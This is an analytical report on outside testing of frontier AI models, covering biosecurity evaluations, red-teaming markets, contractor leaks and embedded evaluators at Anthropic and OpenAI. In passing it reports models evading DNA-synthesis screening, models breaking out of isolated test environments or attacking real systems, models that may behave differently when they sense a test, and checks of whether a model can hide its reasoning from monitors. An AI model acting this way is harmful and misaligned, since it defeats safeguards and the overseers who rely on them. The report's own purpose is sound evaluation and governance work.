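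Astra's score depends on how testers treat the questions it refuses to answer. OpenAI ran the test and got 55.8%, or 63.1% if it counted refusals as correct answers. SecureBio left out refused questions and got 57.8% on a pre-release version. All three figures are far above 31%, OpenAI's estimate for an expert who does better than 80% of colleagues, so the choice of method doesn't change the conclusion here, though it could for a model that scored close to 31%.

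Someone who can answer these questions can't necessarily make a weapon, so SecureBio also gives models practical tasks to do on a computer. One tests whether a model can design genetic sequences that get past the screening used by companies that sell DNA. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that a version of Sol with no trained refusals could evade one commercial screening program on most attempts, using a known method that would be inconvenient in practice. The version intended for release refused the task. A buyer needs both results, because the first indicates what the model might do after a successful jailbreak and the second indicates how it responds to a direct request.

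### How OpenAI uses outside testers

OpenAI shares its models with these testers late in development, when it has a near-final version. The table shows details from published summaries of four tests from 2026. A dash means the summary omits that detail.

| Tester and model | Access | Dates | Published account |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | Two pre-release versions, content filters off | April 2–9 | SecureBio's report |
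| SecureBio, GPT-5.6 Sol | Pre-release versions with filters off, including one without refusals | – | SecureBio's report |
| SecureBio, GPT-6 Astra | Pre-release version, one without refusals and two with safeguards | – | OpenAI's system card |
| Irregular, GPT-6 Astra | – | – | OpenAI's system card and Irregular's report |

This is much better access than any enterprise buyer gets, but SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for only six weekdays, while the EU's Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. SecureBio ran its benchmarks and had three scientists question the model for about 22 hours in total. It didn't systematically test whether the safeguards could withstand jailbreaks, and said it was uncertain how they would hold up against a determined user.

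Some tests come after a model is in use. SecureBio tested Sol's biological safeguards only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations. Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%. OpenAI could still improve the safeguards before a wider release.

Public evaluators face similar limits. After six hours of expert effort, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. OpenAI says it fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI couldn't properly test the final safeguards. UK AISI also examined whether Astra could hide its reasoning from monitors, but couldn't complete the agentic tests. Astra's system card discloses this and notes that limited time restricted the depth of the analysis.

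Developers write the system cards, so they decide how to summarise an outside test. OpenAI gave SecureBio and Irregular four paragraphs each in the Astra card. A tester that publishes its own report can correct a misleading summary. SecureBio controls its public reports, and developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable results. Irregular also published its own findings on Astra, although it didn't disclose its fee, the dates or how many hours its staff worked.

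Without a separate report, readers depend on how much the developer chooses to explain. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) checked developers' write-ups of chemical and biological tests against a list of what readers need to know. OpenAI's card for its o3 model at least partly covered 11 of 20 applicable items for one test and 8 of 22 for another. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, no test's write-up got more than 5 out of 19. Developers also described the same benchmarks differently, including SecureBio's virology test, which makes their scores harder to compare.

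### What ordinary red-teaming products look for

OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra's resistance to hidden instructions, looking for data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorised payments. Promptfoo and AIUC test for prompt injection, leaked data and harmful content. Most of these failures would hurt the company that runs the product, or its customers.

A test for harmful content may well include requests about weapons, but it usually measures only whether the model refuses, which can be misleading. In one exchange from its work on GPT-5.5, SecureBio asked for a protein design tool suited to a purpose that could be dangerous. The model declined to recommend one, but then listed several correct answers and said which was commonly suitable for harmless work of the same kind. An automated judge that looked for a refusal could easily have passed this reply.

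A refusal test also can't show how much a jailbroken model would help an attacker. To measure that, a tester needs a version of the model that doesn't refuse and experts who can tell a useful answer from one that sounds confident but is wrong. The travel company has neither, and its vendor probably can't get either.

### Why the travel company wouldn't buy the test

Even with access, the travel company would have little reason to pay. Suppose it faces a 5% chance each year of a data leak that would cost it $10 million. Its assistant also has a one-in-a-million chance of contributing to a disaster that does $10 billion in damage. The company is worth $200 million, so that is the most it can lose.

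| | Data leak | Disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance | 5% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Damage if it happens | $10 million | $10 billion |
| Expected yearly cost to society | $500,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected yearly cost to the company | $500,000 | $200 |

A test that halves the chance of a leak saves the company $250,000 a year, so it is clearly worth buying at $30,000. A test that halves the chance of disaster saves the company $100 a year and saves society $5,000. That test might cost $2 million if it needs virologists, special access and a secure laboratory for the software. Even a company that cared about other people's losses as much as its own would not buy it at that price.

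If 100,000 companies use the same model, their products together carry an expected $1 billion a year in disaster damage, of which the companies would bear about $20 million. If each company bought its own $2 million test, they would spend $200 billion to prevent $500 million of damage a year. A single test of the shared model costs $2 million and prevents the same damage, provided the developer fixes the problems it finds.

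Separate tests would probably achieve even less than this, because an attacker who failed with one company's chatbot could try any of the other 99,999. Fixing the model itself protects every company's chatbot.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has reliable figures for the real ones. But even if the true risk were a hundredth as large, the single test of the shared model would still prevent $5 million of damage a year.

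The sensible buyer is therefore the developer, or someone acting for the public with the developer's cooperation. A specialist has few possible clients and high fixed costs. SecureBio had to write and review its 322 virology questions whether three developers used them or 300. A software vendor can spread such costs across thousands of subscribers.

### Whether developers buy enough

The small number of buyers could reflect a sensible division of labour. An AI developer can test a model once for every company that uses it, just as a coach manufacturer crash-tests its vehicles so that travel companies don't have to. Limiting who holds biological tests is also safer. SecureBio withholds dangerous details from its public reports, and storing copies of its full tests on the servers of 100,000 companies would be hazardous.

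But a developer doesn't bear the full cost of a disaster either. Suppose it would pay for a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost sales. Halving the risk is then worth $50 million a year to the developer, so it will pay $2 million for a test. Now suppose the test finds a problem, and fixing it would delay the release and lose the developer $200 million in sales. The fix is worth $500 million a year to the public but only $50 million to the developer, so a developer that considers only its own accounts will release the model without it.

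The market is therefore likely to fail more in how developers use test results than in whether they order tests. The published record broadly fits this. OpenAI brings in Irregular and SecureBio, but it sometimes gives testers little time. SecureBio complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that companies often set the scope themselves and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. Developers' own policies also commit them to little. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many thresholds rest on words such as "severe", which let a developer decide after a test whether the result crosses the threshold.

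There is also evidence that developers sometimes do more than a narrow calculation would suggest. After deciding that Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI added a system that watches the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and said this took significant computing power. Reputation, fear of regulation and concern for the public can all motivate such measures. Outsiders can't tell how often these motives are enough, because they rarely learn which measures a developer considered and rejected.

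Governments and donors can help with some of this. A government can run its own tests, as Britain does through UK AISI, or hire a firm such as Irregular. Donors can pay for work that no developer would commission, including comparisons that embarrass developers. But a bigger budget wouldn't have let UK AISI check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 without time and access from OpenAI. Funding is more useful when a law or contract guarantees testers that time and access.

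SecureBio proposes requiring federal agencies to insist on independent biological tests of any model they buy or deploy, and protecting developers from liability if they submit to testing and deal with the risks. The purchasing rule would give developers that want government contracts a direct financial reason to comply, but it wouldn't reach those that sell nothing to the government.

The liability protection is riskier. In the example, the prospect of paying a tenth of the damage is the developer's main financial reason to prevent a disaster. If taking a test were enough to remove that liability, the developer would have less reason to fix what the test found. SecureBio's condition that developers also address the risks is therefore essential, and someone other than the developer would have to judge whether the risks had been addressed.

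The division of labour also breaks down for models that anyone can download. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compared 52 models from ten developers and found that even the best downloadable model refused fewer than half of the dangerous biological prompts. Since later repairs won't reach copies already in use, the most important decision is whether to publish the model at all, and testing has to come before that decision.

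A few deployers should pay for specialist tests too. A company that connects a model to protein design software or a laboratory robot creates dangers that a test of the model alone may miss. The company knows better than the developer what its product can do, and it can't assume that the developer tested the model with those tools. SecureBio already has tasks in which models use both kinds of tool.

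### The opposite complaint, about everyday harm

Kalkar and colleagues, who object to the new laws' focus on catastrophe, also criticise a draft bill that Anthropic put to Congress. The draft suggests that the government act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk" of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An assistant that wrongly refused thousands of refunds would fall far below that threshold. A policy framework on Anthropic's website likewise gives priority to biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make these risks worse.

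Kalkar and colleagues point out that businesses need evidence about their own use of AI. In a survey they cite, 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used it in at least one part of the business. Evaluators trained mainly to answer developers' questions may not help these businesses much. Kalkar and colleagues also warn that the small pool of evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, and that the two groups tend to share ideas about which risks matter.

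Their own list of American laws and proposals only partly supports the complaint. Five of the eight measures do not focus on catastrophic risk. Connecticut's pilot scheme, for example, will judge whole systems against standards set by the state. But the only two measures that the list marks as mandatory, in Illinois and in the proposed FRONTIER AI Act, are both about catastrophic risk, so the complaint is stronger about what governments would require than about what they have considered.

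Enterprise vendors cover much of the everyday harm that falls on their clients, but they have less reason to look for harm to other people. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 applicants, who each lose $5,000 as a result. The total harm is $5 million, but if only 2% of the applicants find out and win compensation, the employer pays $100,000. The employer has far too little reason to test the tool for bias, just as the travel company has too little reason to test for disaster, because other people bear most of the damage in both cases.

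The two problems need different kinds of test, though. One thorough test of a model's knowledge of virology is useful to everyone who deploys the model. Unfair hiring depends much more on the employer's instructions, data and decisions, so a test at one company may reveal little about another. Kalkar and colleagues similarly note that if one company uses a model to screen job applicants and another uses it to draft emails, only the first may need an independent evaluation.

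More money for Irregular and SecureBio would therefore do almost nothing to help the rejected applicants. Testing for everyday harm requires testers who know the setting and the people affected. Kalkar and colleagues cite a proposal to include people with disabilities in red teams and run trials in the homes, workplaces and public places where people use the product. The travel company could try a small version by asking a few blind customers to change a booking through its assistant.

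## Giving outside firms unreleased models: confidentiality and leaks

OpenAI gave SecureBio a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with no trained refusals so that SecureBio could measure how much the model might help with a biological attack. This kind of access improves the test but also makes a leak more harmful, so developers restrict what testers can access and what they can reveal. Some of these restrictions weaken the test, and others keep the results from the public.

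### What a tester holds before release

Testers usually reach an unreleased model over the internet, while the model stays on the developer's computers. A stolen login is less serious than a stolen copy of the model because the developer can cancel the login. But the thief can use the model until then and keep its answers afterward.

| What the tester holds | Harm if it leaks | How long it needs protecting |
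|---|---|---|
| Access to the unreleased model | Strangers use it before its safeguards are ready | Until release |
| Access to a version without refusals | Strangers get help with cyberattacks or weapons that the public version would refuse | Until models just as capable are freely available |
| Attacks that work | Criminals use them on the released product | Until the developer fixes the flaw |
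| Launch plans | Competitors change their own plans in response | Until the launch |

Test records can also endanger people who have no connection to the developer. Irregular's test of GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in real software, including a common browser. Anyone who stole those records could have attacked users of that software until its makers fixed the flaws.

Launch plans are hard to hide from testers. OpenAI gives them a near-final version, so the dates of a test can help them guess the release date. Developers also leak plans themselves. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the public first learned of Mythos because a security lapse had left details of it in an open database.

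### Scale AI's new shareholder

Scale AI supplies developers with training data, much of it labelled or written by contractors. In June 2025 Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of the firm and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Scale's other customers included Google and OpenAI, so the deal raised fears that Meta would learn about its rivals' work. Days later OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Reuters reported that Google also planned to leave.

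Meta's stake in Scale may not have been OpenAI's main reason for winding down its work with Scale. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had begun doing so before the deal because it needed more specialised data. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. The report about Google relied on unnamed sources, and Scale declined to comment on OpenAI's decision.

The same month, Business Insider reported that Scale had left clients' documents open to anyone with the link, and later found the same problem at Surge AI, another data contractor. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI*, which reposts part of the Surge story, describes a large collection of material on Surge's work for Anthropic that anyone with the link could open on Google Drive. Surge restricted access shortly after Business Insider asked about it, and said it took data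 security seriously.

These documents concerned training, and the reports don't mention red-teaming, so the two cases show a general risk of using contractors. But a red-teaming vendor can also be bought, as Scale partly was. If a competitor bought the travel company's vendor, it might also get a list of the assistant's weaknesses. A client can guard against this with a clause that lets it end the contract and have its records deleted if the vendor's ownership changes.

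### The breach at Mercor

By the time of the Meta deal, OpenAI was relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help train models. Mercor also had a breach in spring 2026, after a hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected login details from companies that used the library.

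Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed the breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected. Mercor said it had acted promptly to contain the problem and that outside investigators were at work. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor didn't answer specific questions about these claims. Nolan also cites unconfirmed reports that the breach exposed clients' datasets and secret projects.

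The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor after the breach, while OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations. By July, though, Mercor was in talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, double that of the previous October, and its customers still included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Fear of losing clients gives a contractor some reason to invest in security, but Mercor's case suggests this incentive may be limited.

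Mercor's workers may have suffered more direct harm. OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026) counts at least seven class actions and says the exposed data included biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers. A red-teaming vendor that records its testers' screens to deter leaks faces a similar risk, because the recordings create a second copy of every successful attack, which hackers can steal.

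These accounts contain no report that the breach exposed red-teaming work. Like the Scale case, it shows a general risk of using contractors, but it also seems to have contributed to the next leak, which involved an unreleased model.

### Outsiders reach Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. Mozilla used it to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since.

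Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents, but the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the vendor's environment.

One member of the forum reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the contractor evaluates Anthropic's models and that the group got in with this person's credentials. Quiroz-Gutierrez adds that the group guessed the model's location from information about Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained from Mercor. If so, a leak about training data at one contractor made it easier to reach an unreleased model through another.

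This is the closest of the three episodes to a leak from a red team, because the contractor reportedly tested models. The outsiders were able to use Mythos, but they aren't reported to have obtained a tester's attacks or findings. They reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but a criminal group with the same access could have used it to look for flaws in other companies' software until the access ended.

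eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* noted that neither Anthropic nor the press had named the contractor. There also seems to be no public account of how the investigation ended. Other developers that use the firm therefore can't tell from public reports that they should check their own arrangements with it.

### How developers protect what they share

A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which the vendor promises not to reveal what it learns. It discourages the vendor from advertising its findings or selling them to a competitor, because the developer could sue. It doesn't stop hackers like those who attacked Mercor, and the threat of a lawsuit is weak against a small firm. If a leak cost a developer $100 million and the vendor was worth $5 million, the developer could recover at most $5 million.

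Confidentiality agreements can also leave other developers' models less safe. Many attacks work on several developers' models, as Gray Swan's contests showed. A tester who found such an attack under a strict agreement with Anthropic might not be allowed to warn OpenAI or Google.

Isolating a test environment from the internet keeps a model with hacking tools from attacking real systems and makes it harder for test data to leave. This matters most when a developer has removed the model's safeguards, since isolation may be the only barrier left. Axios reports that during the incidents involving Irregular's test environment, Anthropic was testing its models without the extra safeguards it puts on public ones, and had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, the environment was connected to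 the internet, and the models treated real companies' systems as part of the exercise.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also mentions an incident that OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier, in which several of OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated environment. Isolation can therefore fail because of a mistake in the setup or because the model is good at escaping. Testers should check the connection themselves before they start and watch it during the test.

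Isolation makes testing less realistic. An agent without internet access has to work with imitation websites and inboxes, which leave out much of what it would encounter in use. The travel company's assistant might handle 50 invented web pages safely and still follow an instruction on a real hotel's site. The model may also detect that the setting is artificial and behave differently.

Named-user access gives each approved tester a separate login, so the developer knows who is using the model and can cut one person off without stopping the test. A tester can still share the login, as may have happened with Mythos, but the developer can restrict each login to approved computers and look for signs that several people are using it.

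The main benefit may be that fewer people have access. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the 40 companies. If each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the access, the chance of at least one leak is about 1% with 12 people and about 95% with 3,000.

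The same arithmetic applies to finding flaws. If one person in 500 could discover a certain attack, a group of 12 would have about a 2% chance of including such a person, while a group of 3,000 almost certainly would. This overstates the disadvantage of a small team, because a developer would choose experts rather than people at random. Still, Gray Swan's contests have shown that a lot can depend on one inventive participant. A developer can get some of the secrecy of a small team and some of the reach of a crowd by giving a few vetted experts the version without safeguards, then letting a crowd attack a version with safeguards under an invented name.

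Testing on the developer's premises gives the developer the most control. Testers use its computers and leave with only the notes it lets them take. Brundage and colleagues suggest a narrower version for audits, in which only part of the team sees the most sensitive material, on site and under a restrictive agreement. Working on site would have prevented a leak like the one at Surge, because the contractor would have had no documents to leave open.

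Testing in the developer's office is also the most inconvenient arrangement for testers. They have to travel, may not be able to use their own software, and have to stop when the visit ends. If SecureBio had needed to spend its few days with GPT-5.5 in San Francisco, some of its scientists might not have been able to take part. The arrangement can also expose the vendor's secrets. If SecureBio ran its virology questions on a developer's computers, the developer could keep a copy and train a later model on them, which would make future scores meaningless. Testers who work in the developer's office may also find it harder to criticise the developer.

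Another option, proposed by Brundage and colleagues, is to have an AI system analyse or summarise documents for the auditor when they are too sensitive to share. This keeps the text private, but the auditor has to trust the summary and would need some way to check that the developer hadn't influenced it.

### What confidentiality hides

A vendor bound by a strict agreement may not be able to say which models it has tested, let alone what it found. Alice, for example, names some of its clients but cited confidentiality when asked which of their models it had tested. A buyer therefore can't check how those models performed after release, one of the few ways to judge Alice's work from outside.

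The problem is worse if the client can block publication. Suppose a vendor tests 20 models and finds serious problems in eight. The 12 developers with good results all allow publication, but only two of the other eight do. Readers see 14 reports, of which two, or 14%, describe serious problems, while the true share is 40%. Even if every published report is accurate, readers will think the models are much safer than they are.

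Brundage and colleagues similarly complain that developers rarely disclose the exact conditions of a test, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results.

Developers have a good argument for some control over what testers disclose. Without it, many would refuse to share unreleased models, and a private report that gets a flaw fixed is better than no test. Companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and conventional security testers under similar terms. But the argument is much stronger for some information than for the rest. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it helps criminals, but they would learn almost nothing from the testers' hours, level of access or number of successful attacks. Once the model is on sale, its name and the test dates are no longer sensitive either.

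A contract could therefore let the vendor publish a summary that leaves out the attacks by a fixed date after release. The EU's Code already sets a similar limit for some outside evaluators, and SecureBio and METR, another nonprofit evaluator, have their own publication terms. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the developer correct factual errors in an audit report but not influence its conclusions. Executives, the board and, in some cases, regulators would get the full text, and the public would get a summary or a redacted copy.

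Readers of a redacted copy can't tell whether the missing passages were dangerous or only embarrassing. Anthropic tried to address this in its risk report on Mythos by giving the redacted passages to an internal review team and promising to show them to some outside reviewers. It asks all of these reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate. This is a useful check if the outside reviewers are free to publish their objections.

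## Anthropic, Accenture and METR: outside evaluators placed inside an AI company

Most outside testers get a few days or weeks with a nearly finished model and must rely on the developer's account of how it trained the model and what went wrong. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can read internal records and question staff. In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave this role to Accenture, a consultancy it pays, and METR, a nonprofit that had already reviewed several of its risk reports.

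### From the promise to the first report

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked every leading developer to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so even if no other company did (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

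Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). It will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developer intended). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. That averages at least $200 million a year each, but it is a forecast of investment, and Accenture's fee could be much smaller.

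Anthropic pays for the evaluation directly. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that when Anthropic announced this, it said the money should come from pooled or government funding, but that neither exists yet.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio as an evaluator and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

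Since then, METR's *Updates* has listed reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, dated October 20 and November 5. On November 5, METR also published its own assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Accenture doesn't seem to have published any findings yet.

### How the two arrangements differ

| | Accenture | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Anthropic | Not Anthropic, though it supplied free use of its models for the November assessment |
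| Other business with Anthropic | Large customer, and sells services based on Claude | None known |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team |
| Right to publish | Not settled in September | METR publishes its results |
| Power to redact | Not settled in September | Anthropic can remove some sensitive information |

Some details of METR's access come from a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), which also says that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. The blanks in Accenture's column may simply reflect how new the arrangement is. Anthropic said in September that many details were still undecided and that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

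Accenture's other business with Anthropic creates a conflict of interest that is harder to dismiss, because a report that Claude was unsafe would make the companies' joint products and services more difficult to sell. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude and that tens of thousands of Accenture's developers would use its coding tool, Claude Code, in Anthropic's largest deployment of the tool to date. The two companies also set up a joint business group and planned products for banks, insurers, hospitals and governments.

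Accenture could have a financial reason to soften its findings even if the fee Anthropic pays doesn't depend on them. Suppose, hypothetically, that Accenture earns $40 million a year from evaluating Anthropic and $400 million from helping clients use Claude. A harsh public report that cut the Claude revenue by 10% would cost Accenture as much as losing the evaluation contract. Arthur Andersen had a similar problem when it audited Enron while also selling it consulting services.

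Accenture has a good reason to look for faults, because its clients run their businesses on Claude and will blame Accenture if an assistant it installed leaks their data. But Accenture can protect those clients by reporting a flaw to Anthropic privately, so this gives it less reason to publish flaws than to look for them.

Choosing a consultancy also has practical advantages. METR's six people can't examine everything Anthropic does, and Accenture can hire on a much larger scale. Anthropic says Accenture will draw on its knowledge of how businesses use AI, which nonprofits that specialise in catastrophic risk often lack. If Accenture publishes its work, a company like the travel company might learn more from it than from METR's.

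### What METR could publish in November

METR's assessment is the best evidence so far of how this access works, although most of the work took place before October 15. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, starting about a month before Amodei's promise. They did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work over eleven weeks. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens (the units developers use to measure use of their models), mostly to analyse data.

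METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. An outsider with access only to the finished models would struggle to estimate how much of the speedup was due to AI, because that depends partly on how many people and how much computing power Anthropic used.

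Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

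According to METR, Anthropic said it removed confidential material that could help its rivals move faster. That explanation is plausible, since details of how a company doubled its rate of progress would be valuable to competitors, and faster progress elsewhere could also create risks. Evaluators can also lose secrets. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to publicly available models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either.

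The redactions make METR's independence more important. If METR had published all its evidence, other researchers could have checked its conclusion, regardless of who paid for it. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on its judgement as well as its honesty.

It isn't clear which result Anthropic would have preferred. METR published the assessment shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and an estimate of very fast progress could attract investors but also alarm regulators.

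### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on September 12. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models secretly work against their developer. METR will set its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

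Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and other bad behaviour in its models. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

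Transluce faces the tightest restriction on models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will test at least one of them but can't publish the results. These models may be more capable than any on sale, and outsiders have no other way to examine them. Transluce's full findings go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and Transluce can also take complaints directly to the committee.

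*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a different restriction on Apollo, which can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that OpenAI had skipped a safety test. If OpenAI refused to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but makes access to staff less useful. Apollo considers the right to explain such limits publicly essential to the deal (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

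Mowshowitz notes that Goodfire's role looks more like contract work. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it also plans to publish some of what it learns.

Many AI safety researchers say the programme falls far short of what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees that it doesn't provide employee-level access, but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily. He also thinks the programme may well satisfy the White House accord, whose terms are less demanding. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which will be a better test of whether OpenAI means to keep Altman's promise.

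### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

On September 18, the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on what would make embedded evaluation credible. The Forum is a group of twelve research organisations. More than 100 people signed the letter, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR, Transluce or SecureBio, which could gain access and influence if developers followed the letter's advice, though everyone signed in a personal capacity.

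The table applies the five conditions in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) to three of the arrangements. The verdicts are rough because some of the arrangements' terms are not public.

| Condition | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with editorial control | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| Several evaluators with different expertise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
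| Openness about methods, terms and findings | Unclear | Partly | Partly |
| Protection from retaliation | Weak | Partly | Partly |
| Access equal to that of senior staff doing similar work | Unclear | Nearly | No |

The first condition rules out evaluators that an AI company owns or governs, that have other significant commercial business with it, or that accept any reward that depends on their findings. Accenture clearly fails this condition because it has other business with Anthropic. METR and Transluce have no known business of that kind with the companies they are evaluating, but they give up some editorial control when they accept redactions.

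The second condition is that developers use several organisations and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. Anthropic and OpenAI both use several. Readers will learn more if two evaluators examine the same question, which is less likely at OpenAI because it divides topics among its evaluators.

The third condition allows companies to redact only what they must to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment was broader, although its stated reason might count as protecting intellectual property. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to reconcile with the letter, because it applies even to results that would reveal no secrets. OpenAI does better on another part of this condition,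 which lets evaluators communicate directly with the board.

The fourth condition is that evaluators are protected from retaliation, such as lawsuits over unflattering results, and have funding that would continue after a harsh report. Anthropic can pressure Accenture by ending its contract. It has less financial influence over METR, which says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But Anthropic controls METR's access, as OpenAI controls Transluce's.

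Under the last condition, outside evaluators would get the same access that a company gives its own senior staff for similar risk assessments. "Employee-like" is vaguer, because it could also describe the access of a junior sales employee. METR's access comes close to the letter's standard.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

The Forum also has a formal standard called AEF-1, which METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use. It runs to about 19 pages and includes a checklist that evaluators fill in. Three of its requirements deal with independence:

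- The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts in each evaluation, including whether any of its staff on the project also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

METR appears to meet all three requirements in its November assessment. Transluce has published a policy and has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. Accenture could probably meet the requirements too if it published a policy and disclosed its business with Anthropic, because Anthropic doesn't control it. AEF-1 seems more lenient about such business than the letter, which says that evaluators shouldn't have any.

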